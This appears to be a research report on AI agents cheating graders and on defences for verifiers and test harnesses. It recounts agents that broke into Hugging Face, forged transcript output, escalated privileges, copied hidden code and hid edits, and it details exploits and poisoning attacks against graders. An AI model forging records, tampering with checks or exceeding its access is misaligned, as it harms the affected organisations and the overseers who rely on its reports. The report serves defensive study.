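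Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions because they expected the scorer to read it. They developed a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI's technical report states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems inconsistent with METR's finding of false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. A judge model that scores an agent by reading its transcript would be vulnerable to such forgery.

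On July 19, after the period that METR examined, an agent took control of the live container that held its target and replaced the software that handled connections to it. By then, other agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

### Missed warnings and OpenAI's response

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server in the same way, and they advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the server failed on July 4, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on July 7. The first agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

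OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from the environment where agents run, and by July 25 had stopped all training and use of the internal model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of misconduct.

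Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Schneier, a security writer, asked why OpenAI wasn't facing charges under American computer crime law.

### Cheating that earned reward during training

The attack on Hugging Face happened in an evaluation, so it didn't directly change any model's weights. But while investigating it, OpenAI found earlier cases from reinforcement learning runs in which cheating had earned reward.

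In one incident, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in this testing interface, used it to reach the hidden program and copied the code into its submission. In its reasoning, it had briefly questioned whether this was allowed. The grader gave the submission a high reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. In another incident, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

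Both graders may have judged the final result correctly, since the copied library presumably worked and the post had the right time. As in the poisoned maths prompts, the reward depended only on the outcome, not on how the policy reached it.

Agents also used material that other agents had left behind. On May 12, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on the package server asking for it, and the next day other agents began finding such notes. OpenAI reports that, in rare cases, later messages offered the answer to one question and asked for the answer to another. Agents that share a server can therefore get answers from earlier attempts, even if the developer has hidden the reference answers. OpenAI suspects that this behavior grew out of legitimate training in which agents work together.

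OpenAI searched past training runs and found that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings for hidden files, evaluation code or system settings became more common over one run that contributed to the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorized messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Most cheating was much simpler and usually involved finding answers on public websites or in version history.

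OpenAI says that reinforcing this behaviour may have contributed to the incident. That is plausible, because learned cheating led to wider misconduct in Anthropic's study of production training. But OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without these flaws, and the internal model's training also rewarded persistence and teamwork. The setting also mattered, as agents in a test OpenAI built afterwards were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and system prompt of its public products.

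### Reports about other models

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, the model that copied fixes from Git history, first reported a SWE-bench score of 81.4% and lowered it to 76.2% after a rerun without the leak. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers, but its score fell by only 5.2 points, which suggests that it could have solved many of those tasks without copying. A count of cheating attempts can therefore overstate how much the cheating raised a score.

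In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cheated in more than 30% of runs in some evaluations. o3 did so on a small set of AI research tasks in which agents could read the scoring code, but it cheated in under 1% of runs on a larger set of software tasks.

Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes both rule-breaking and concealment. In one case, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the project's change history. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

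The table sets out the cases in which a model reached a particular source or part of a test.

| What the model reached | Model | Reported by | Stage | Effect on score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's internal systems | Internal OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR | Evaluation | None | OpenAI blocked the test and shut down the internal model |
| Stored copy of a benchmark program | Internal OpenAI model | OpenAI, METR | Evaluation | None found | OpenAI removed the package server |
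| Hidden copy of a software library | OpenAI model in training | OpenAI | Training | High reward | OpenAI expanded monitoring of training |
| Update time on a simulated website | OpenAI model in training | OpenAI | Training | Positive reward | OpenAI expanded monitoring of training |
| Later fixes in Git history | IQuest-Coder-V1 | *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* | Evaluation | Inflated | Developers reran the benchmark |

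### How common cheating is now

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often models cheat. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and only a small percentage took part, since about 1,200 used the main message board. But METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of those joined in. Either percentage could be reported as the rate of misconduct, but they wouldn't predict what the same model would do on solvable tasks without a message board.

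A standard set of tests allows a fairer comparison between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

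Gray Swan's cheating rates cover more than attacks on graders. According to Faisal, an agent also cheats if it reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or if it crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Because cases like this don't involve changing what a verifier reads, the rates don't measure how likely a model is to tamper with its own reward.

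A low rate is also only limited reassurance. The tests use 11 environments and repeat each variant of a scenario five times, so a figure as small as 0.8% may come from very few runs. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, whereas the July agents spent days on tasks that were often impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they reasoned more.

### Cases that nobody noticed

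OpenAI found the training cases only because an attack on another company led it to search its old records. Until then, the rewards had been processed as normal. Developers who have not searched their own records may have similar cases, and they have little reason to publish any they find. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent incidents that affected outsiders or public benchmarks.

METR's long investigation may have missed things. OpenAI chose the dates that METR examined and could remove confidential details from METR's report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. Swarm traces' *Revealing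 the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September by outside researchers working from public traces, describes many behaviours that had not been public before, including ignoring a warning from Hugging Face, trying to remove traces of their work, and searching the company's internal messages for information about the agents' evaluation.

In all of these incidents, the models themselves broke the rules, usually to do better on their tasks. None involved an outsider poisoning a source to change a developer's rewards. The substituted benchmark program is the closest parallel, because an outsider who broke into a package server could make the same swap. An outsider would also have less reason to leave a visible trail. The July agents caused an outage, set off security alerts and discussed their plans in writing. If a verifier accepted a false page, the only trace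 would be an ordinary-looking reward in the training logs.

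## Tests of defences for retrieved evidence

A single persuasive passage can mislead a verifier that reads ten together, so one defence is to judge each passage separately and take a vote. Wu and colleagues tested this against their own attack, ADMIT, with GPT-4o as the fact-checker and five planted and five clean passages retrieved for each claim. Voting made the attack more successful on all four benchmarks, raising the average share of reversed verdicts by 21.3 percentage points, from about 68% to about 89%.

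The probable reason is that genuine passages often settle a claim only when read together. Suppose a claim says a bridge is the oldest in its county. One genuine page gives the year the bridge opened, and two others give the years its rivals opened. A verifier can confirm the claim from all three pages, but from any one alone it would return "not enough information". ADMIT's passages are each meant to settle the claim alone, so each produces a definite vote for the wrong verdict, while many genuine passages produce no vote for either side.

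Wu and colleagues also tried two ways of grouping the passages before reaching a verdict. In one, they sorted the passages into three groups by vocabulary and took a vote across the groups. In the other, GPT-4o wrote an extra passage from memory, sorted it in with the rest and adopted the verdict of the group it was most confident about. Both methods lowered the attack's success but didn't stop it. Grouping lets passages support one another again, whether they are genuine or planted.

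### Filters tested on fact-checkers

A verifier that could recognize and remove planted text wouldn't need a vote. Wu and colleagues tried 15 anomaly detectors on 100 planted and 100 clean passages, and the best classified 68% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A fake-news classifier wrongly flagged only 2 of 2,000 clean passages, but it caught only 53 of 2,000 planted ones. ADMIT's passages are fluent and on topic, so little in their wording helps a detector identify them.

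He et al. tested three defences against Fact2Fiction, their attack on fact-checking systems that split a claim into questions. One rewords the claim before checking it, so that passages written for the original wording match it less well. Another divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by meaning and discards the tighter one, because an attacker's passages tend to resemble each other. The table gives the results when planted passages equalled 1% of the clean ones.

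| Defence | DEFAME: verdict reversed | DEFAME: any wrong verdict | InFact: verdict reversed | InFact: any wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 55.8% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| Rewording the claim | 39.4% | 56.1% | 39.4% | 59.9% |
| Discarding the tighter cluster | 26.0% | 47.2% | 26.6% | 47.5% |

Discarding a cluster worked better against the older PoisonedRAG attack than against Fact2Fiction, and cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on DEFAME from 33.5% to 10.0%. Fact2Fiction writes passages for many different questions, so they probably cluster less. On DEFAME, the filter reduced reversed verdicts by 16.4 percentage points but wrong verdicts overall by only 8.6, so about half of the improvement came from replacing one kind of wrong verdict with another. The last defence that He and colleagues tested looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, but it had little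 to detect because planted and clean passages scored much the same.

Even the defence with the best result may not protect a training run. In the earlier example of a hard question, training reinforced a planted falsehood if the verifier accepted it more than about 7% of the time, and 26% is well above that. Neither team adapted its attack to the defences, so an attacker who knew about them might succeed more often.

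### How many planted passages a majority tolerates

Voting can come with a mathematical guarantee against planted passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, gets an answer from each group and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer, so the guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the defence, as long as the number of planted passages stays below a limit.

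To see where the limit lies, suppose a verifier retrieves ten passages and judges each one separately. Before the attack, $h$ of them support the true verdict and the others are silent. An attacker plants $m$ passages, which all vote for the falsehood and, in the worst case, push $m$ supporting passages out of the top ten. The truth keeps more votes than the falsehood only if

$$h - m > m$$

so $h$ must be more than twice $m$. Everitt and colleagues' theorem on corrupted observers gives the same condition. The table shows how quickly silence uses up the margin, counting a tie as a failure.

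| Supporting passages out of ten | Planted passages tolerated if silent passages don't count | Planted passages tolerated if "not enough information" can win |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | The truth loses with no attack |
| 2 | 0 | The truth loses with no attack |

ADMIT planted five of the ten passages, so no majority rule could have guaranteed the right verdict in that test, even if every other passage had been conclusive. Passages that neither support nor refute the claim could also decide the vote. Ignoring them would make the verdict correct more often when nobody is attacking, but the verdict would then depend on very few pages, especially for obscure facts.

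One way to let honest passages support each other is to compare larger combinations of them. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible group of $n$ passages from the $K$ retrieved. With $m$ planted passages, most of the groups are clean if

$$\binom{K-m}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Eight passages make 56 groups of three. One planted passage leaves 35 clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. The method therefore tolerates one planted passage, whereas a vote among eight conclusive passages would tolerate three. Larger groups provide more context for the honest evidence, but each planted passage contaminates a larger share of them.

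PRA-RAG converts each group of passages to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the group closest to the majority, and gives the language model a weighted average of that group's passages. When 20% of the retrieved passages for questions from the MS MARCO dataset were false, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of questions correctly. The proof shows that there is a limit to how far planted text can shift the numbers that represent the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A clean majority may also consist mostly of passages that don't address the disputed point.

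### Defences built for question answering

Most published defences for retrieved evidence, including RobustRAG and PRA-RAG, protect question-answering systems. The table gives attack success rates for three more question-answering defences: Cordon-MAS, TRIS and RAGuard. Their developers didn't test them on a dedicated fact-checker. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists protecting verification systems from manipulation as one of three main open challenges.

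| Defence | No defence | With the defence | Attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon-MAS, average of five question sets | 27.5% | 2.1% | Up to 63.3% |
| TRIS with default settings, one question set | 67.0% | 3.0% | 32.0%, or 15.0% with an extra check |
| RAGuard, one question set | 2.9% to 10.1% | 0.0% | Not tested |

#### Keeping retrieved text away from the final decision

A model can detect contradictions in its evidence and still repeat the false part. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, but this only reduced attack success from 34% to 24%. They instead propose information-flow control, which prevents the model that writes the answer from receiving any retrieved text.

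One model reads the documents and reduces them to short factual claims, each labelled with its source. An auditor then gives each claim a risk score:

$$R = I \times (1-S)$$

$I$ measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and $S$ is the share of claims about the same subject from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65. For example, a claim with an influence of 0.8 and no outside support scores 0.8 and fails. If half of the related claims agree with it, it scores 0.4 and passes. Another model, the gate, decides whether the remaining claims are enough for an answer, and the last model writes one only if they are.

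Removing the auditor weakened the defence most. In a separate set of runs, attack success averaged 6% with the full system, 29% without the gate and 41% without the auditor. Of the five question sets, SciFact is the closest to a test of a verifier because it consists of scientific claims to confirm or reject. The defence cut attack success on SciFact from 62% to 2% in the main experiment, but attacks on another sample of its questions succeeded 26.5% of the time with the defence in place.

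Yu and colleagues also designed attacks against the auditor. Planted documents that supported each other passed every check 63.3% of the time, because their agreement raised $S$. Contradictory evidence meant to confuse the gate passed 32.7% of the time, and plausible false claims passed 16.7% of the time. An attacker who can plant several pages can therefore defeat most of the protection. Groups of agreeing pages also misled search agents in the earlier experiments.

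The system also declined to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack. The answers it did give were right more often than an undefended system's, but because of the refusals it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system. Each question cost 2.8 times as much to process.

#### Layered filters

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, place two quick filters between the search and the model. One clusters the retrieved passages and keeps the largest cluster. The other drops any passage whose opening words nearly repeat the question, because attackers often copy the question into a passage so that the retriever will select it. The second filter alone cut attack success from 67% to 4%.

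An attacker who knows about the filter can reword the copied question. When Munir and colleagues did this, the retriever still returned 4.97 of every five planted passages, and the filter removed almost none of them. With both filters running, the attack succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 45% without a defence.

An optional third check asks a language model to answer from memory and drops passages that strongly contradict that answer. It reduced the reworded attack's success to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. On ten questions about events after the model's training, where a verifier most needs help, the check removed nothing because the model had no remembered answer to compare with the passages. Munir and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew which clustering model or thresholds the defence used.

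To check that they had compared rival defences fairly, the team also tuned a simplified version of RobustRAG. It then allowed 6.7% of attacks to succeed on the same question set and 3.3% on another, where TRIS had allowed 14%. These tests used only 30 questions each, and the team does not claim that TRIS is more secure. At its default settings, TRIS uses much less computation than RobustRAG, which needed 31 to 36 model calls per question.

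*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) looks for planted text by testing how each retrieved passage affects the answer. The model answers once with all five passages, then five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. The filter removes the passage whose absence changes the answer most or makes the model more certain. This takes six model calls instead of one.

No attack succeeded in the tests with this filter, but the attacks were weak even without it. They had succeeded on at most 10.1% of the 33 to 190 questions in each setting, so the filter never had more than about 19 successful attacks to stop. Kumar and colleagues point out that the filter can miss two planted passages with the same falsehood, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. They didn't measure how often this happens. The filter can also discard good evidence, because leaving out the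 only genuine page that confirms a true claim may change the answer more than leaving out any other page.

#### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

The existing method RAGForensics traces a wrong answer back to the documents that caused it, but somebody has to notice the error first. TRACE, described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looks for planted answers before the model replies. It measures which words in each document most influence the model and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several documents.

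With balanced settings, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions. The false alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. This is a serious drawback for a verifier, which normally treats agreement between sources as a reason to accept a claim. At these settings, TRACE also requires an influential phrase to appear in at least four of the five retrieved documents, so it would usually miss a single planted page.

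Tracing backwards may be more useful after training. If a developer has kept the passages the verifier read and later discovers that the model learned a false date, they could find the page responsible and every other reward it affected. That wouldn't remove the false date from the model's weights, but it would show which prompts need retraining.

### Choices particular to training rewards

Unlike a search service, which has to answer whatever its users ask today, a developer running reinforcement learning can choose the questions, decide how old the evidence should be and skip any answer that is too hard to check. Most of the defences this allows are supported by argument rather than experiment, because none of the defence trials above trained a policy.

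**A frozen, vetted collection.** A frozen collection is safe from later edits but keeps any falsehood already in it. Binary RAR shows that a policy can learn from stored pages, but its developers didn't test the pages against an attacker. He et al. planted their passages in fixed collections, which other researchers had built with Google Search from sources that included sites where anyone can post. Their attack simulates someone editing a page before the developer saves it, and freezing the collection gave no protection.

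The collection of stored pages therefore needs vetting, and text detectors are a poor tool for that. A developer could instead select pages by publisher and editing history, for example by keeping only text that has stayed on a page for several months. Some of the stored facts would then be out of date, so an old page could contradict a true answer about a recent event. The collection would also cover fewer topics, and the developer would have to drop prompts with too few stored pages.

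A developer could limit who can write to the sources by excluding forums, wikis and other sites that accept public posts. This would have removed about a fifth of the pages that agents retrieved in the WARP study, including much of the first-hand discussion of products and software. It wouldn't stop someone who breaks into a trusted site or sets up a convincing imitation of one.

*ReliabilityRAG* presents a defence for web search that favours more reliable documents instead of excluding the rest. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the defence withstands a limited amount of planted text. It also reports that the defence resists attacks better than earlier methods while staying accurate on clean evidence. Those tests concern generated answers, so the effect on a reward has yet to be established. An attacker who edited a highly rated page would also benefit from its rating.

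**Barring pages the policy wrote or chose.** A verifier can run its own searches and ignore any page that the policy posted, edited or cited. Blocking the policy from posting online prevents the most direct attack, but the wording of the policy's answer can still influence which pages the search finds. Searching with the original prompt would reduce that influence but find less evidence about the answer's particular claims.

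This rule also conflicts with citation rewards, because computing them requires reading the page the policy cites. A verifier could use that page only to check the citation and use other sources to decide whether the claim is true, but it would then reject some true claims that only the cited page supports. The closest experimental support comes from Uesato and colleagues, who tested decoupled feedback only in a simulated world with a much simpler kind of corruption.

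**A second verifier with different sources.** In the earlier example with one planted falsehood, a single verifier accepted both the truth and the falsehood 95% of the time, and each had an advantage of +0.36. Suppose the reward also requires a second verifier to accept the answer, and this one uses clean sources and accepts the falsehood only 5% of the time. The falsehood then passes both checks 4.75% of the time. Its advantage drops to −0.41, while the truth's rises to +0.45.

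If the second verifier finds the same planted page, the falsehood's advantage stays at +0.36. Using a different model to read the same sources probably wouldn't help much, because ADMIT's passages misled ten models besides the one the attackers had practised on. Different search engines may also return the same page, or copies of it. A second verifier also requires extra searches, and the two together would wrongly reject about 10% of true answers instead of 5%. The 10% figure assumes that their mistakes are independent, which the defence trials don't test.

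**Withholding reward when sources conflict.** A verifier could decline to score a claim when credible sources disagree about it. This is hard to do because GRPO compares answers, and a reward of zero counts as a bad score. In the bridge example, if the verifier treats the dispute as a lack of support, an answer with nine supported claims and a disputed opening year earns 9/11, or 0.82, under the precision part of the VeriScore rule. An answer that leaves out the year and keeps the other nine claims earns 9/10, or 0.90. Training would teach the policy to omit the year.

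Leaving the disputed claim out of both counts avoids this problem. Answers that say 1931, say 1934 or omit the year would then all earn 9/10, so training would favour none of them. If the reward is all-or-nothing, the developer could skip the whole prompt.

This rule reduces the training signal. Cordon-MAS's gate applies a similar rule to answers, and the system declined to answer 40% of questions even without an attack. An equally cautious reward might lose a comparable share of its claims. An attacker could also plant a contradiction to stop the policy from learning a true fact. The rule works only if the verifier sees at least one honest source that contradicts the planted ones. If the attacker can forge everything the verifier sees, as in the proof about two worlds with the same evidence, there is no conflict to detect.

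## Tests of defences for graders that run code

While a verifier that searches the web depends on text that strangers write, a test harness depends mostly on things its developer set up, such as a container, packages and tests. The developer can therefore try to block the policy's access to them entirely.

### Grading in a separate sandbox

The main remedy for tampering is to grade in a second, clean sandbox that holds the tests. The agent works in the first sandbox, and when it stops, the developer copies only the outputs the task asks for to the second. If the agent replaced the test program or left a process running, neither reaches the second sandbox.

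Zeng and colleagues, who found exploitable graders in 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks, automated this conversion. Their program runs a task's reference solution in a disposable container, records which files changed, and uses that record to list the outputs to copy. The first list is broad, usually including the task's whole working folder, because a legitimate solution fails if one of its files isn't copied.

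Copying the whole working folder into a clean sandbox can also copy files the agent has tampered with. In a task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, the folder held the project's tests. An agent could replace them, and the clean sandbox then ran the replacements. Copying only the source file that needed fixing prevented this.

Copying only a short list of files into the clean sandbox isn't always enough either, since the grader often has to run them. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the grader runs each one to check its output and time it. Even when only the solution file was copied, a submission could read the correct answers saved in the sandbox and return them.

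Running the tests in a separate sandbox from the agent does little against an outside attacker. In this set-up both sandboxes start from the same stored image, so a compromised package in that image would run alongside both the agent and the tests. Separation does help if the malicious package arrives later, for example because the agent installed it while working.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zeng and colleagues therefore treat separation as a starting point and repair each task in rounds:

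1. **Attack.** A "hacker" model gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the grader's code and the list of copied files but can't edit them. A judge model checks that a rewarded attempt really was a cheat.
2. **Repair.** A "fixer" model studies the cheat and changes the grader, the agent's sandbox or the list of copied files.
3. **Review.** A reviewing model compares the task before and after, and blocks repairs that remove real checks, hide the tests or change what counts as finishing.
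4. **Replay.** The repaired grader has to accept every solution in a stored collection of honest ones.
5. **Fresh solve.** A model that has seen neither the grader's code nor the reference solution attempts the original task and has to pass.

If a repair fails any of the last three steps, the fixer receives the reason and tries again. An accepted repair becomes the target of the next attack. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds and can stop earlier if the hacker finds no more successful attacks.

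The fresh solve catches mistakes that replaying stored solutions misses. In a task to build an image classifier, one repair shortened the list of copied files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. A new honest solution then failed because it needed a file the repair had removed from the list. The fixer put the file back and kept the other new checks.

The loop is meant to let a weaker model protect graders from stronger ones, so the team ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna and then had three stronger models attack the resulting graders. They used 102 Terminal Bench tasks and allowed three attempts per task in each setting. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded for the most effective attacker, Claude Opus 5.

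| What the model received | Original tasks | After separation only | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to cheat, no other help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Told to cheat, with eight known types of exploit | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Told to cheat, with the grader's code and the list of copied files | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Asked to solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

All three attack settings include an instruction to cheat, so none of them measures how often the model would cheat unprompted. Once the sandboxes were separate, attacks were less successful with the list of known exploits than with no help. Most of those exploits replace a program that the tests call, and that doesn't work when the tests run in a different sandbox.

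A policy in training can't normally read the grader's code, but it gets feedback on far more than three attempts. For a long training run, the figure is probably between 12.1% and 63.1%. Opus 5 still beat 71.6% of the repaired tasks at least once when it could see the code.

The team also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without separation, Opus 5 succeeded in 92.8% of hacking attempts with the code in view. When the hacker couldn't read the grader's code during repair, Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2%. Removing review, replay and the fresh solve lowered the hacking success rate to 57.5%, but honest success also fell, to 71.2%. That would be a poor trade-off in training, since tests that reject honest work can favour cheating.

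Repairing in rounds also worked better than collecting up to 15 successful attacks and making a single repair. After the single repair, Opus 5's attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time when it could see the code, or 72.5% if the team skipped the checks on honest solutions. The comparison isn't quite fair, since repairing in rounds cost about $1.45 per task in model fees and the single repair cost $0.24.

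The Astropy task suggests why repeated rounds matter. After the fixer added its own tests, the hacker disabled a comparison function that those tests imported from another library. The fixer wrote a replacement function, and the hacker overwrote that too. Later attacks forged answers, skipped tests or ended the run early. The version repaired only once still relied on the imported function because nobody had yet attacked its new tests. When Opus 5 could see the code, it beat that version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

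Results were weaker on 155 tasks from SETA, the automatically generated collection, which resembles training data more closely than a hand-built benchmark. Opus 5's success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% without help, and from 98.9% to 74.2% with the code in view. Honest success fell by 5 points for Opus 5 and 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A loop can stop finding attacks even when some remain. On one KernelBench task, it stopped after five repairs because three attacks in a row had failed, but Opus 5 then found another. This attack moved the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it. Zeng and colleagues measured attack success, but they haven't trained a policy on the repaired tasks to measure the effect on learning.

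The loop assumes that the task is sound. It never changes the instructions, so a poisoned prompt that pairs a maths problem with a harmful request would remain, and the grader's correct verdict on the maths wouldn't count as an exploit. An outsider who supplied a corrupt reference solution could even benefit from the replay step, which requires every repaired grader to keep accepting that solution.

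### Design flaws that survive patching

BenchJack, the auditing system from *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, has its own repair loop, in which a coding agent patches the benchmark against BenchJack's exploit and BenchJack audits the patched version from scratch.

Blocking a known exploit is usually easy. *Gaia2*, for example, did it by adding a check on message style. After one round of patches, BenchJack's original exploits worked on almost no tasks. But when BenchJack searched for new exploits, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. After three rounds on those four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), the share was below 10% on all of them and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

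SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit after patching. The paper attributes this to designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment. A patch adds or changes checks, but the agent can still alter the software that runs them. Zeng and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their repairs on Terminal-Bench did little against an attacker who could read the code unless they separated the sandboxes first. SWE-bench Pro fits this explanation less well, because the paper lists isolation failure among the benchmark's main flaws, but the patches held up fairly well.

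The zeros call for some caution because BenchJack found the flaws and was also used to check when none were left. Zeng and colleagues instead tested with stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs. A similar test might find exploits in OSWorld or WebArena that BenchJack missed.

### Testing a grader before training

Developers can also look for a grader's mistakes before training any policy against it. One method, borrowed from software engineering, is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd or malformed inputs to see where it goes wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to graders for maths answers, short Python functions and JSON tool calls.

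Ray wrote a careless and a strict version of each grader and gave both the same generated answers, most of them wrong. An answer that the careless version accepts and the strict one rejects points to a possible exploit. The strict graders accepted no wrong answers, while the careless ones accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs.

The checks were added one at a time to measure the effect of each. The careless maths grader took the first number anywhere in the answer. Requiring a marked final answer cut its false positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance brought it to zero. For code, the checks that helped most were ignoring printed text, which halved the false positive rate, and adding hidden tests, which brought it to zero.

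An attacker needed very little feedback to find these errors. Ray's program searched a fixed pool of answer templates for a wrong answer that the maths grader would accept. It found one within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all of them. A simple learner that adjusted how often it used each template ended with an average reward of 0.97 from the careless maths grader, but only 17% of its answers satisfied the strict one. When trained on the strict grader, it scored 0.91 on both measures.

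Ray planted the errors and wrote the strict graders to fix them, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about graders in use. In a more informative test of existing software, an open-source checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right number in ordinary prose without the required final-answer format. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. Another program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so a developer who looked only at its false positive rate of zero would have overrated it.

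The exposure formula from Lyu and colleagues requires both how often a grader accepts a kind of wrong answer and how often a particular policy will write one. Fuzzing estimates only the first. Running the grader on samples from the untrained policy provides the second, at least for mistakes the policy already makes.

Some simpler tests use obviously wrong submissions. BenchJack's developers recommend running an agent that submits nothing, since any task that gives it points has a flaw. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, use a similar test in a system where a coding agent writes the graders. The agent must rewrite any new grader that accepts a known failure, such as the task's untouched starting state. The graders also prioritise the final state of the environment over the policy's own account, because a policy can write that it cancelled a booking when it didn't.

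The Veritas team checked existing official graders before using them as a standard. In one check, they deleted part of a grader and looked for test submissions whose verdict changed. If none changed, the submissions were too weak to show whether that part worked. Writing graders automatically isn't yet a substitute for careful design, though. Veritas's graders agreed with the official ones at 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

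None of this detects a corrupted reference answer, which a strict grader would enforce more reliably than a careless one.

### Safeguards inside a shared sandbox

Sometimes a grader has to inspect and run the agent's work where the agent left it. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks from the data company Surge AI. A grading model reads the transcript, examines the code and judges it against a list of criteria. It treats test results as evidence, so passing every test doesn't by itself decide the score.

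Because the agent could have tampered with the sandbox, the benchmark has seven groups of safeguards.

| Safeguard | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader can reach only the servers that run their models | Looking up answers or contacting other servers |
| The repository has no other history, and the criteria arrive after the agent stops | Finding the answer in the sandbox |
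| The grading model sees the agent's changes alongside the test results, with tags around text that imitates its instructions | Rewriting the tests or injecting a prompt |
| The system stops leftover processes and ignores instruction files in the workspace | Interfering after the agent's turn ends |
| The step that records changes doesn't trust the repository's Git settings | Hiding an edit |
| The grade comes from the model's own output, and the system checks that the grading program is unaltered | Forging a grade |
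| The system logs suspicious signs, such as a reward file that existed before grading | Tampering that the other measures miss |

Heiner and colleagues report no attempts to break these safeguards. They compared three other grading models with software engineers, and each model agreed with an engineer on 85% or 86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. But agreement on a fixed set of attempts is weak evidence of how well a grader will work when a policy trains against it, as Huang and colleagues' brace exploit showed. Treating test results as evidence makes forged results less useful, but gives the policy a stronger incentive to find text that persuades the grading model.

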